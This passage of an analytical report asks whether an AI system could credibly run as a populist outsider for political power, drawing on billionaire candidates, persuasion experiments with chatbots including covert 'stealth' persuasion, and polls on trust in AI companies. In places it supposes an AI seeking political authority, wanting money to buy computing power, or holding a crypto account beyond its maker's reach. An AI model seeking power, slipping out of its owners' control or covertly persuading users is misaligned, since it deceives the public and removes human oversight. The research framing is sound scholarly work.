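Ross Perot made his fortune in data processing, much of it for government health programmes, and ran for president of the United States as an independent in 1992. He paid for the campaign himself, bought half-hour blocks of television time and promised to clean up Washington. He won 19% of the vote but no votes in the Electoral College. ANO entered government after winning the same share in 2013, and Forza Italia's 21% was enough to make Berlusconi prime minister. Perot persuaded nearly as large a share of voters as Berlusconi did, but under the American electoral system that share won him no office.

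Tom Steyer, a hedge fund founder, also got about a fifth of the vote when he ran for governor of California as a Democrat in 2026. The Miami Herald's *Ad nauseam* (2026) reports that he spent $216 million of his own money and had more than 1.9 million of over 9 million votes when he was eliminated in the state's primary. That is roughly $110 a vote. The top two candidates advance to the general election whatever their party, and Steyer was third, just over 200,000 votes behind the second-place Republican.

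Steyer is the billionaire who came closest to doing what signalling theory would recommend. He had left his fund 14 years earlier, which he said meant giving up an enormous amount of money, and he and his wife had pledged to give away most of their wealth. He described himself as "the billionaire who wants to tax other billionaires", although Fortune (2026) noted that he had only tenuously backed the tax proposal that Californians were likely to vote on. Chevron and Meta spent heavily against him, and he said he was proud of his enemies.

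This may have helped Steyer, whose support in one poll rose from 1% before he entered the race to 19% shortly before the primary, though his advertising must account for some of the rise. But rivals kept bringing up the sources of his money, including his fund's investments in fossil fuels and private prisons. Sheri Sadler, who had bought advertising for his presidential campaign, told the newspaper that voters who see too many advertisements start to feel that a candidate is trying to buy them.

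Weigel (2026), in *Why Democrats rejected ‘class traitor’ Steyer in California*, argues that liberals now associate wealth with conservatism and Trump. One of Steyer's strategists told Weigel that "billionaire" had effectively become the candidate's first name. Weigel also attributes the rejection to a concern unrelated to credibility. Democrats feared that their votes would split so widely that two Republicans would advance, and many moved to Xavier Becerra, who led in the party's own polls. By the end, in Weigel's account, Steyer had become the clear choice of progressives.

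Outsiders also need the public to be fed up with whoever is in charge. Axios' *What millions couldn't buy in California's two biggest races* (2026) makes this point about Steyer, whose fellow Democrats were more worried about Trump than about their own state government. Berlusconi, by contrast, ran after the governing parties had collapsed, and Thaksin after a financial crisis.

Michael Bloomberg won three terms as mayor of New York, largely with his own money, then spent about $1 billion on the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries and won only American Samoa. He took no donations in any of these races and presented this as independence. But he never really ran as an enemy of the elite, so his 2020 defeat shows only that money and freedom from donors weren't enough to win.

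Elon Musk announced a new "America Party" in July 2025, after falling out with Trump, but dropped it without running a candidate, so voters never got to judge it. He abandoned the plan although few people have ever had as much money or as large a media platform of their own. According to Gioino (2026), in *Billionaire Vivek Ramaswamy's millions*, he went back to funding other people's campaigns in 2026 and spent more than $200 million on the Republican Ken Paxton, who lost a Senate race in Texas.

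Ramaswamy lost the race for governor of Ohio on the same night, after spending an estimated $36 million of his own money. *Why Vivek Ramaswamy lost* (Chowdhury, 2026) puts the result at about 52.3% for the Democrat, Amy Acton, and 44.4% for him, in a state Trump had won by 11 points two years earlier. He had copied Trump's combative style. According to a CNN report quoted in Political Wire's *Ramaswamy’s Trump Playbook Faces Test in Ohio* (2026), he was betting that voters would reward "never-back-down bombast".

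This defeat supports only limited conclusions. Republicans lost all over the country that night, and an advertisement in which Acton's estranged mother called her a liar drew criticism from both parties. Skinner (2026), in *Amy Acton beats Vivek Ramaswamy, defying GOP attack ad*, adds that Trump's falling approval and frustration over the cost of living had made the race competitive. An anti-establishment candidate normally hopes for an unpopular government, but Ramaswamy's own party held both the presidency and the governorship, which made it awkward for him to run as an outsider.

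The cases also differ in whom the candidates attacked. Berlusconi ran against the left and career politicians. Thaksin eventually attacked an elite of generals, royal advisers and rival politicians, but the World Populism Dataset records no hostility to the rich in his rhetoric. Trump and Babiš mostly attacked politicians and journalists. These four could describe an elite that didn't include them. Steyer attacked billionaires and large corporations, so he had to ask people to make an exception for him. A corporate-built AI would face the same difficulty if its audience resented technology companies, but might avoid it if the audience mainly resented politicians.

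### What a list of winners hides

Nearly all of these candidates said in some form that nobody could buy them, including Thaksin and Trump, who won, and Steyer, who lost. Studying only the winners wouldn't show whether the claim helps, so researchers would need to compare how often winners and losers made it.

Of Kamarck and Muchnick's 183 self-funding candidates, 33 won and 150 lost. Suppose that nine in ten had claimed to be too rich to be bought, and that the claim had no effect. About 30 of the winners and 135 of the losers would have made the claim. It could still look effective, because hardly anyone remembers the losers.

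The Brookings commentary partly shares this problem. It names 19 billionaires who ran for office around the world and describes only two as losers. One of the others, Manuel Villar, had won seats in the Philippine Senate but came third in the 2010 presidential election, so whether he counts as a winner depends on the campaign.

Comparing winners with losers would still leave out the people who never ran. A billionaire can commission polls, see that he would lose and decide not to run, so those who do run have better prospects than billionaires in general. The best-known wealthy outsiders chose to run, won, and then became famous abroad. Any estimate of an AI's chances based on their careers has to account for the wealthy people who never ran, who lost, or who won but remained little known abroad.

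Even a full list couldn't show why people voted as they did. Some of Berlusconi's voters wanted to stop the left, and many of Thaksin's wanted health care. The record does show that great wealth and close ties to the powerful don't automatically disqualify a candidate. That refutes the strongest form of the objection to an AI, but it doesn't show that voters regularly believe such people are outsiders.

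### Owning a fortune and having an owner

"Too rich to be bought" combines two claims, one about control and one about motive. Trump said no donor could tell him what to do because he was paying for his own campaign. Thaksin's version was that he had no reason to steal because he already had enough money.

An AI could claim with some plausibility that it has no motive for corruption, since it has no mansion to pay for and no relatives who need jobs. Albania's government made a similar argument in 2025, when it put an AI called Diella in charge of public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. But a misaligned AI might want money for its own purposes, such as buying computing power, so having no home or family is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems.

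A billionaire's own money lets him defy donors, party leaders and employers. A corporate-built AI can make almost no such claim to independence, because it is part of the company's wealth and the company can retrain it or switch it off. Richer owners don't make the AI more independent, and may make it less so, because they have more to protect and can afford to keep control.

Giving the AI its own money would only partly fix this. The law generally doesn't treat AI systems as persons who can own property, so a company, a trust or an individual would have to hold the money for the AI and could refuse to spend it. An AI might in practice control a cryptocurrency account without anyone's help, but its maker could still alter the AI.

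A company could instead hand the AI over to an independent foundation, but people would be right to ask who ran it. Berlusconi chose an old friend who could be trusted to protect his interests, and Babiš's first trusts didn't satisfy the auditors. A transfer to people whom the company couldn't choose or remove would be more convincing, but the AI would still have an owner. It could claim that its new owner was better than the old one, which is a much weaker claim to make to voters than having no owner at all.

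The table sets out the features that seem to have helped the four winners and whether a corporate-built AI could share them.

| Feature | Winners who had it | Could an AI share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fortune that frees him from donors | All four, to some degree | No | The AI is part of someone else's fortune |
| No apparent need for bribes | Thaksin made the argument | Unclear | It has no household to support, but may want resources and has an owner who wants profits |
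| A record of success that suggests ability | All four | Yes | People can see for themselves what it does well |
| A life story of rising from little | Thaksin | No | It has had no such life |
| Direct access to a mass audience | All four, through media they owned or attracted | Yes | Leading chatbots already talk to many millions of people, as long as their companies allow it |
| A national organisation | All four | Unclear | It would need people willing to stand for office and campaign |
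| Inside knowledge that he turns on the elite | Trump | Unclear | It may know a good deal about its maker, but it hasn't left |
| Attacks by the establishment | Thaksin, Trump and Babiš | Unclear | Its maker might really try to stop it, but people may think the quarrel is staged |
| Blunt speech unlike a politician's | Trump and Babiš | Unclear | It can imitate the style, but companies train their systems to be polite |
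| Benefits that people have already received | Thaksin by 2005, Babiš by 2025 | Unclear | Many people find AI useful, but may credit the company or nobody |
| Discredited rivals | Berlusconi especially | Yes | Any newcomer can benefit when the established parties are unpopular |
| The legal right to stand for office | All four | No | A human would generally have to stand on its behalf |

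## Experiments: when people believe an outsider claim

Experiments can test, at least in principle, whether people believe an outsider claim like Berlusconi's or Trump's, which election results can't show. Researchers show people the same candidate or message with one detail varied at random, then compare the reactions. Experiments on human speakers test what makes someone seem independent of the powerful, while those on AI mostly test how well a chatbot can change people's minds about a policy.

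### Arguing against one's own interest

*On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966) tested whether speakers are more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. Participants read an interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, who argued that the courts should have either more power or less. The criminal was unconvincing when he argued for weaker courts, which would have suited him, but about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

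A chatbot that criticises its owner might benefit in the same way, since people would expect it to defend the company. But the criminal stood to lose if readers agreed with him, and he wasn't seeking authority over the courts. An AI that criticised its owner while seeking political authority would have an obvious motive for doing so. The experiment suggests that people might believe such an AI's criticism of its owner, but they could still refuse to give it power.

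### The liar who seemed authentic

In *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue*, Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2018) tried to explain how voters can find a politician authentic when they know he lies. Eight days after the 2016 election, they surveyed 402 Americans about Trump's old claim that the Chinese invented the concept of global warming. The survey described the claim as false, and most Trump voters accepted this. About 62% of them still rated him highly authentic, and they were more inclined than Clinton voters to see the claim as a protest against the elite.

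The explanation depends on the kind of lie. A politician who lies about an affair hopes nobody will find out, so he still publicly accepts the rule against lying. A politician who says something everybody can see is false openly defies that rule. People who think the establishment is illegitimate may see the rule as another thing it imposes on them. The lie also makes the politician unacceptable to the establishment, and that sacrifice makes his claim to be an outsider more believable.

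Hahl and colleagues tested this with two invented student elections, in which the candidates disagreed about banning alcohol on campus. They recruited 424 people online for the first experiment and 400 for the second. Participants ranked some paintings, supposedly to reveal their personality type, and were told that they shared a type with one of the candidates. The type was actually random, and it gave them a weak reason to side with a candidate without involving their own politics.

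The researchers also varied whether the system seemed fair. In the unfair version of the first experiment, the established candidate had useful contacts among the college's administrators and had ignored a student who asked for help with financial aid. In the fair version, he had gone out of his way to help. His opponent, who was against the ban, had never served in student government. In the second experiment, the candidate against the ban came from the established group. In the unfair version, the administration sided with the newcomers against the college's traditions.

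Finally, the candidate against the ban either told the truth or an obvious lie. In both cases, he said that a study linking alcohol on campus to sexual assault hadn't passed peer review. Some participants had read that this was true. Others had read that the study had passed, and they also saw him accuse the researchers of having a radical feminist agenda. Participants then rated how authentic he seemed, from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings among people who shared his type.

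| Candidate against the ban | How the system seemed | Rating when honest | Rating when lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider (first experiment) | Unfair | 3.68 | 5.61 |
| Outsider (first experiment) | Fair | 4.46 | 3.46 |
| From the established group (second experiment) | Unfair | 4.71 | 5.22 |
| From the established group (second experiment) | Fair | 4.72 | 3.68 |

Lying raised the outsider's rating by almost two points when the system seemed unfair and lowered it by one point when it seemed fair. Participants who shared the other candidate's type never found the liar more authentic than the honest version. Trump and Clinton voters responded similarly. Eastwood, in *When the ‘lying demagogue’ is the authentic candidate*, quotes Zuckerman Sivan as saying that anyone can find such a candidate appealing if they feel aggrieved enough.

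The second experiment slightly supports the idea that a corporate-built AI could credibly pose as an outsider. The candidate belonged to the established group, but breaking the rules still made him seem more authentic to people who felt mistreated. However, the gain was only about a quarter as large as in the first experiment. His group had also lost the administration's favour, whereas a company worth more than a trillion dollars would struggle to present itself as a victim of the establishment.

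A chatbot might also get less credit for an outrageous lie. The candidate's lie works because listeners can tell he knows it is false. Chatbots often get facts wrong, so people could easily take a false statement for a malfunction, and the company could apologise and correct it the next day. A truthful and polite AI would resemble the honest outsider, whose rating in the unfair system was the second lowest in the table.

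These results warrant caution because each version of the story had only about 50 participants per type. The lie also always came with an insult, so either the lie or the insult could have produced the effect. Participants estimated how enthusiastically opponents of the ban would support the candidate, rather than voting themselves. Their estimates broadly followed the authenticity ratings, though less closely in the second experiment. Aggrieved participants rated the outsider as less considerate when he lied (3.07 against 3.36), so they didn't think he was good in every way. This makes it more believable that they were responding to his defiance.

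### What voters learned about Trump's father

Unlike real candidates, the student candidates had almost no history for an opponent to dig up. In August 2015 the financier Anthony Scaramucci dismissed Trump as someone who had inherited his money and so couldn't credibly run against the establishment. In *An Inherited Money Dude from Queens County*, titled after his insult, McDonald, Karol and Mason (2018) tested whether Trump's inheritance mattered to voters.

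Many Americans didn't know that Trump came from a very wealthy family. Only about half of those surveyed in August 2016 and June 2018 said he did, and 63% said so in late 2017. The press had paid the subject little attention. In a search of leading American newspapers from January 2016 to the election, McDonald and colleagues found 107 articles that mentioned his father, Fred, and 663 that mentioned Trump and divorce.

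The June 2018 experiment had 809 participants. To inform half of them about Trump's background, it first asked how aware they were that his father was a wealthy businessman who had lent him money to start his business and millions more to keep it afloat. Everyone then rated how well two statements described Trump: that he cared about people like them, and that he was a good businessman.

On a scale from 0 to 1, Republicans who saw the question rated him 0.67 for caring about people like them, compared with 0.79 among those who didn't. They rated his business ability 0.82, compared with 0.91 among those who didn't see it. Democrats who saw the question also gave lower ratings, 0.06 instead of 0.10 for caring and 0.25 instead of 0.31 for business.

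These are large drops for a sitting president about whom most people had already made up their minds. People already knew that Trump was rich, so the damage came from learning how he got rich. But the Republicans who learned about the loans still thought well of him on both counts, and the experiment didn't measure whether they would vote for him. In a separate survey, 977 people placed his childhood family on a five-step scale from poor to very wealthy. Their approval of him was about 5 points lower for each step up the scale, after allowing for party and other characteristics. This is weaker evidence, because people who disliked him may have been more willing to believe he was born rich.

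Information about an AI's owner could do similar damage if people didn't already know it. But people who know that a large company makes ChatGPT might react very little to a reminder, even if they care a great deal about who owns it. A weak response to disclosure could mean that ownership doesn't matter to people or that they had already taken it into account, so researchers would need to find out what participants knew beforehand. An opponent might do more damage by revealing something less familiar, such as how the AI's maker had trained it to discuss the company's business.

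### Knowing that a machine wrote it

Several experiments have tested the more basic disclosure that the source is an AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a short argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the arguments. One group read that the author was an expert AI model, another that it was a human policy expert, and the third read nothing about the author.

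The arguments raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label made no detectable difference. Compared with no label, it changed support by 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so the label is unlikely to have reduced the arguments' effect by more than about a fifth. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result.

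The label did call the AI an expert, which may have offset any distrust of machines. Gallegos and colleagues also deliberately chose little-discussed policies that don't divide the parties. They ran the survey in July 2024, when AI was less of a political issue than it is now. Older participants were an exception, as the AI label persuaded them less than the human one did.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which participants judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI. In another experiment, people preferred vaccine messages that appeared to come from human authorities such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

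These findings don't necessarily conflict, because people's opinion of a message is a poor guide to how much it changes their views. Someone can think less of an argument because an AI wrote it and still end up agreeing with it. Low ratings would matter less to an AI whose only goal was to win arguments than to one whose goal was to be trusted with power.

### What conversation adds

A chatbot can also answer objections, which a written message can't. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations shifted views more than a 200-word message by the same model did, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, although the conversations had lasted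 only nine minutes on average.

The researchers also randomly assigned each model a persuasion strategy. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving views by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens sympathetically and draws out personal experiences. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

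These chatbots persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information, as a well-prepared expert does. Some of it was wrong, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A populist instead appeals to people by claiming to be on the people's side. The weak results for moral and personal approaches give no reason to think chatbots would be especially good at this, but they don't rule it out, since none of those approaches set the people against an elite.

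Experiments like these pay people to have a political conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* describes a test in which 3,160 registered voters used a specially built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began slipping in arguments against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

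The hidden arguments shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a ballot on the basic income, the hidden arguments would have made a difference of about 1 percentage point and the open conversation about 21. Four in ten of the people the chatbot was meant to influence never encountered the subject. Those who did usually got only a passing mention, and more mentions didn't seem to make people more likely to change their minds.

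Participants who had the open conversation rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them, and 1.28 higher for seeming biased, than people who had chatted about autumn. The conversation still changed their views, so an AI that openly took sides could be persuasive even if people noticed its agenda. They would have to listen to it first, though, and few people seem to seek out political conversations with a chatbot. In late September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

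Familiarity might make people more receptive. During the first four weeks, participants' average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The hidden arguments had a larger effect on those who trusted it (0.060 standard deviations) than on the rest (0.021), but this difference could easily be chance. People who had used a chatbot for years might respond differently, and might also resent it more if it started making political arguments, since even the hidden arguments made participants a little less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it to a friend.

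### Slant, party and the owner's politics

People also judge whose side a chatbot is on. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), more than 10,000 Americans compared different models' answers to political questions. Republicans and Democrats both saw most of the models as leaning left, and Republicans saw a stronger lean. A chatbot's apparent politics could therefore put off right-wing populists even if they didn't object to its owner's wealth.

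These perceptions seem fairly easy to change. DiGiuseppe and Robison, whose experiment included the warning about Sam Altman's political donations, also asked participants whether ChatGPT was biased. Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their party. After the warnings, more people in both parties thought so, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. The warnings appear to have worked about as well on people with weak party loyalties as on strong partisans.

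After talking to ChatGPT, 34.4% of people who had read nothing beforehand abandoned their original view completely, compared with 22.1% of those who had read the version that mentioned Altman. That version also reduced trust in AI chatbots to give reliable information by 0.10 standard deviations and support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy by 0.24 standard deviations.

Of the results in these experiments, the last comes closest to measuring political authority. People became less willing to let AI perform even the minor role of gathering information. The drop was about as large as the one in ChatGPT's persuasiveness, which suggests that doubts about a chatbot's loyalties can make people less willing to give it a role in government, as well as less persuaded by its arguments. Here too, it is unclear how much of the effect was due to Altman himself.

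ChatGPT's instructions didn't mention the warning, so the chatbot could respond to it only if a participant brought it up. In a real campaign, rivals and journalists would repeat the charge for months, and the AI could answer it each time. Trump answered by presenting his elite ties as a qualification, but nobody knows how well an AI's answer would work. Orchinik and Rand (2026) report in *A Light-Touch AI Literacy Intervention Helps Protect Against AI Political Persuasion* that people can also learn to be more careful in general.

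### Winning an argument and winning support

Nearly all of the AI experiments measure whether people change their minds about an issue, not whether they want the AI to hold power. Someone might accept a chatbot's case against rent control and still strongly oppose letting it run the housing department.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) came somewhat closer in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, where chatbots argued for human candidates and changed some people's voting intentions. A chatbot in that role speaks for someone else, so voters can judge the candidate separately, without having to decide whether the chatbot itself deserves authority.

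People can also support a leader without believing what he says. Most of the Trump voters in Hahl and colleagues' survey accepted that his claim about global warming was false. So an AI's skill with facts may matter less in a contest for power than in a nine-minute conversation. An AI that people saw as their champion might win a following even where a more persuasive one failed.

The experiments on human candidates come closer to measuring that kind of appeal, but their results may not apply to an AI. Hahl and colleagues' participants knew that a student who insulted the college's researchers would have to live with the consequences, and they might not think the same of a chatbot. Participants also saw the invented candidate as their group's champion only if he represented that group, which may be harder for an AI than for any human.

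### Varying ownership and rhetoric together

A more direct experiment would have a chatbot ask for a specific public role, such as deciding which applicants in a city receive housing grants. It would tell half the participants that it sided with ordinary people against a corrupt elite, and give the other half a plain case based on its abilities. Half of each group would also read who owned the chatbot and how rich the owners were, while the rest would read a neutral text of the same length. All participants would then say whether the chatbot should have the role.

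All four groups are necessary because information about the owner could reduce support without making the outsider claim less believable. The invented percentages below, of people who would give the chatbot the role, illustrate the difference.

| What participants read about the owner | Plain case | Outsider claim | Gain from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Owner's identity and wealth, if the owner is simply unpopular | 30 | 40 | 10 |
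| Owner's identity and wealth, if ownership discredits the claim | 38 | 41 | 3 |

In the second row, the owner lowers support for the chatbot by 10 points whatever it says, and the outsider claim works as well as before. In the third row, the claim loses most of its effect. Researchers therefore need to measure the difference between the two gains from the claim, which is 0 in the second row and 7 points in the third. If every chatbot in an experiment made the outsider claim, support would fall from 50 to about 40 in both cases, and researchers couldn't tell them apart.

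Measuring a difference between two differences takes many participants. If N participants are split equally among four groups and their answers have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the estimate is 4σ/√N. Researchers would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, and about 12,500 for a difference of 0.1. DiGiuseppe and Robison's sample was smaller than either, but Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that much larger experiments are possible.

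The choice of participants would matter as much as the number. Hahl and colleagues found that defiance appealed only to people who felt mistreated, so an average across the public could hide a strong response among the chatbot's intended audience. The researchers should measure that resentment beforehand and ask whether people direct it at politicians, experts or the rich, as well as what they already know about the company.

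Another group could hear the same speech from a human billionaire. If the billionaire did just as badly once people learned about his wealth, the chatbot's problem would be wealth in general. If he did much better, its problem would more likely be having an owner or being a machine. Researchers could separate those two explanations by telling some participants that an independent public trust owned the chatbot.

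In other versions, a rival could raise the issue of ownership and the chatbot could reply, and the researchers could measure support again several weeks later. Participants might still readily give a chatbot power in a survey because they know nothing will come of it. The researchers could give the choice real consequences by letting the chatbot control real money, such as part of the participants' payment.

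## Surveys: trust in chatbots and distrust of the companies behind them

If people judge an AI by the company that made it, those who distrust AI companies should distrust their chatbots about as much. Pollsters have asked about trust in both, but rarely in the same words.

### How people see the makers

In November 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 1,754 US adults how confident they were that technology company leaders would act in the public's best interests. Only 4% had a great deal of confidence and 29% a fair amount, while 45% had little and 22% had none. *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) puts confidence in elected officials at 32%, effectively tied with the combined 33% for technology leaders, though Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, describes the 33% as lower than for the other groups Pew asked about.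 Confidence was higher in business leaders (38%), journalists (52%), religious leaders (56%), police officers (71%) and the military (about 75%).

People can distrust a group without seeing it as part of the elite. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether people see AI companies' leaders that way. Navigator, a progressive polling project, surveyed closely contested congressional districts in July 2026 and found that 65% of respondents viewed AI companies unfavourably and 23% favourably. It also found that 65% agreed that AI chief executives are "part of a corrupt elite", while 22% preferred a more positive statement. The quoted phrase almost exactly matches the enemy in Mudde's definition of populism. However, the same statement also accused the executives of selling addictive products and manipulating politics, so people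 who accepted only one of these charges might still have chosen it.

Younger adults seem at least as hostile. *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a CNBC and Generation Lab poll in which most of the 1,088 participants distrusted all nine AI leaders listed. Distrust ranged from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of the data company Palantir. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately That It's Almost Hard to Believe* (Wilkins, 2026) notes that the participants were Americans aged 18 to 34 and that 69% of them distrusted Sam Altman.

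These figures probably exaggerate how strongly young people feel. The shares who trusted and distrusted each executive add up to about 100%, so people who had never heard of an executive apparently had to choose one or the other. In the poll, 79% distrusted Peter Thiel, Palantir's chairman, but when Navigator Research asked adults of all ages about him in June 2026, only 31% had any opinion of him, favourable or unfavourable.

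Pew's published results don't divide people by party, but Morning Consult's do. The polling company regularly asks Americans whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) averages net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it, across ten leading AI brands. In March and April 2026, the average was 18.8 among Republicans, 10.9 among Democrats and 5.9 among independents.

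Trust varies even more with income. When Morning Consult asked in May whether AI companies could be trusted to use AI responsibly, their net score was +11 among people earning at least $100,000 and −22 among those earning under $50,000. An AI that tried to rally poorer Americans against the rich would therefore be seeking support from people who particularly distrust its makers.

### The trust gap

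The best-known evidence that people trust chatbots more than the companies behind them comes from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that consults the public about AI. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* summarises seven rounds of its Global Dialogues, with more than 6,000 participants across 70 countries. It reports that 55% trust AI chatbots, about 34% trust AI companies, and 58% trust chatbots more than they trust their elected representatives.

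CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* explains that the two questions behind the gap differed. Participants said how much they trusted chatbots to act in their best interests and how much they trusted AI companies to do what is right. Someone who thinks a company looks after its customers but harms society could answer yes to the first question and no to the second without distinguishing the company from its product.

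Each round of CIP's survey has only about 1,000 people, an average of about 14 per country, though CIP calls the sample representative of the globe. Participants take part through an AI-enabled interface, which may put off people who dislike AI. About two thirds of participants turn to AI for emotional support at least once a month, whereas only 49% of American adults had ever used a chatbot when Pew asked in February 2026, according to ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026).

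Several American surveys allow a rough check on the size of the gap. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 46% of 5,154 adults surveyed online in July 2026 had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Pew used similar wording to ask about tech leaders. Morning Consult asked the same question about both ChatGPT and its maker, OpenAI. It also asked about AI in general on a scale similar to the one CNN used for AI companies in June. The table compares the results.

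| Surveys | Product | Maker | Gap in points | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP, 70 countries | 55% trust AI chatbots | 34% trust AI companies | 21 | Different questions |
| Rutgers and Ludwig, US | 46% have confidence in AI | 33% have confidence in tech leaders | 13 | Different samples |
| Laughlin, US | ChatGPT's net trust is 18 | OpenAI's net trust is about 9 | 9 | Many people have no opinion of OpenAI |
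| Laughlin and ABC News, US | 63% trust AI a little or not at all | 69% trust AI companies a little or not at all | 6 | Different questions and samples |

People trust the product more than the company in every row, but the American gaps are much smaller than CIP's. The comparison of ChatGPT with OpenAI is probably the most reliable, because the question was the same for both, but 44% of people had no opinion of OpenAI. Some of them may use ChatGPT without knowing who makes it, and so couldn't distrust it because of its owner.

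A chatbot could also inherit much of the distrust of its owner, whatever the size of the gap between trust in the two. Suppose 70% of people would trust a chatbot that nobody owned, and its owner's reputation lowers that by 15 points, to 55%. If 34% trust the owner, there is still a gap of 21 points. To measure inheritance, pollsters would need to see whether trust in an AI changes when people's view of its owner changes.

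### What happened when the owners' politics changed

In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, according to Rutgers. By August 2026, Republicans were the more confident party, at 56% to Democrats' 44%, while the overall figure had barely changed.

The swap may have happened because several of the technology's best-known owners had moved closer to Donald Trump in the meantime, since nothing about the technology itself obviously explains it. A Maine woman in a Navigator Research focus group thought his tax plan made sense given that Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had attended his inauguration. John Gerzema, head of The Harris Poll, told Axios (2026) that in its reputation survey the AI firms had "all shifted to the right", except Anthropic.

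This looks as if people's views of the companies carried over to the technology, although they may have been reacting to President Trump instead. ABC News reports a similar change in views of regulation. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. A Democrat who disliked Trump's handling of AI might have lost confidence in the technology without thinking about who owned it.

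The results for individual brands are also mixed. Musk's xAI lost 5.5 points of net trust in the year to April 2026, the largest fall among the ten brands that Laughlin compares. Google's Gemini gained six points, even though only 26% of the young adults in the CNBC poll trusted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to TechSpot. One possible explanation is that Musk is far more famous than Pichai, and an owner's reputation affects an AI mainly when people know who the owner is. But controversies over xAI's products could explain its fall just as well.

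*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a 2023 American survey that people who trusted AI technologies were less inclined to support restrictions on AI, as were people who trusted AI companies. A popular chatbot could therefore protect its owner from regulation even if few people admired the owner.

### Differences between countries

Most of this polling is American, and Americans trust AI less than people in many other countries. Laughlin's figures for 28 countries put ChatGPT's net trust at 80.4 in Nigeria, 72.5 in India and 55.5 in Brazil, but 18.0 in the United States, 11.2 in the United Kingdom, 6.7 in Australia and 3.0 in Canada. He concludes that distrust occurs almost entirely in the rich English-speaking countries, where net trust averages 9.7, about 30 points below the average elsewhere.

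That conclusion is too strong. Net trust in ChatGPT was lower in Sweden and the Netherlands (about 10) than in the United States, and only slightly higher in Germany, France, Italy and Japan (about 20). The clearer divide is between richer and poorer countries, with some exceptions, such as South Korea at 47.1. However, among the 15 countries for which Laughlin gives the change over the year, net trust fell only in three English-speaking ones, the United States, Canada and Australia. It rose in the other 12, including the United Kingdom.

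Corporate ownership may also matter less in some countries. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Some proposals put governments in charge and others let technology firms regulate themselves. People in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and China preferred governments. Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred the firms.

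Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look for alternatives to the state where it is less able to govern complex technologies. If so, an AI's corporate origins could be a smaller handicap in Brazil than in Britain. But people can accept a company regulating its own products without accepting its AI as an ally against the elite.

### Everyday help and political power

People may trust chatbots more than the companies behind them because they judge a chatbot separately from its owner, in which case they might keep trusting it if it entered politics. Or they may trust chatbots only for everyday help, and would withdraw that trust if one sought power.

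American surveys mostly support the second reading. Many people use AI without trusting it much. In a Quinnipiac University poll reported by The National (2026), 51% said they used AI for research, but only 21% trusted the information it gave them most or almost all of the time. A February poll by YouGov (2026) found that 58% trusted AI not much or not at all.

People are even warier of letting AI make important decisions. In the Rutgers survey, 72% had used a major AI tool and 27% used one every day. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admissions, parole or priority for a medical procedure. More would accept it as an assistant, for example 34% for hiring and 26% for parole, but about half thought AI should have no part in such decisions.

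Expectations follow a similar pattern. Laughlin reports that when Morning Consult asked Americans about the next five years, those who expected AI to improve their daily lives outnumbered those who expected harm by 7 points, but pessimists about its effect on democracy and elections outnumbered optimists by 16. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that 8% of adults had asked a chatbot about that year's elections.

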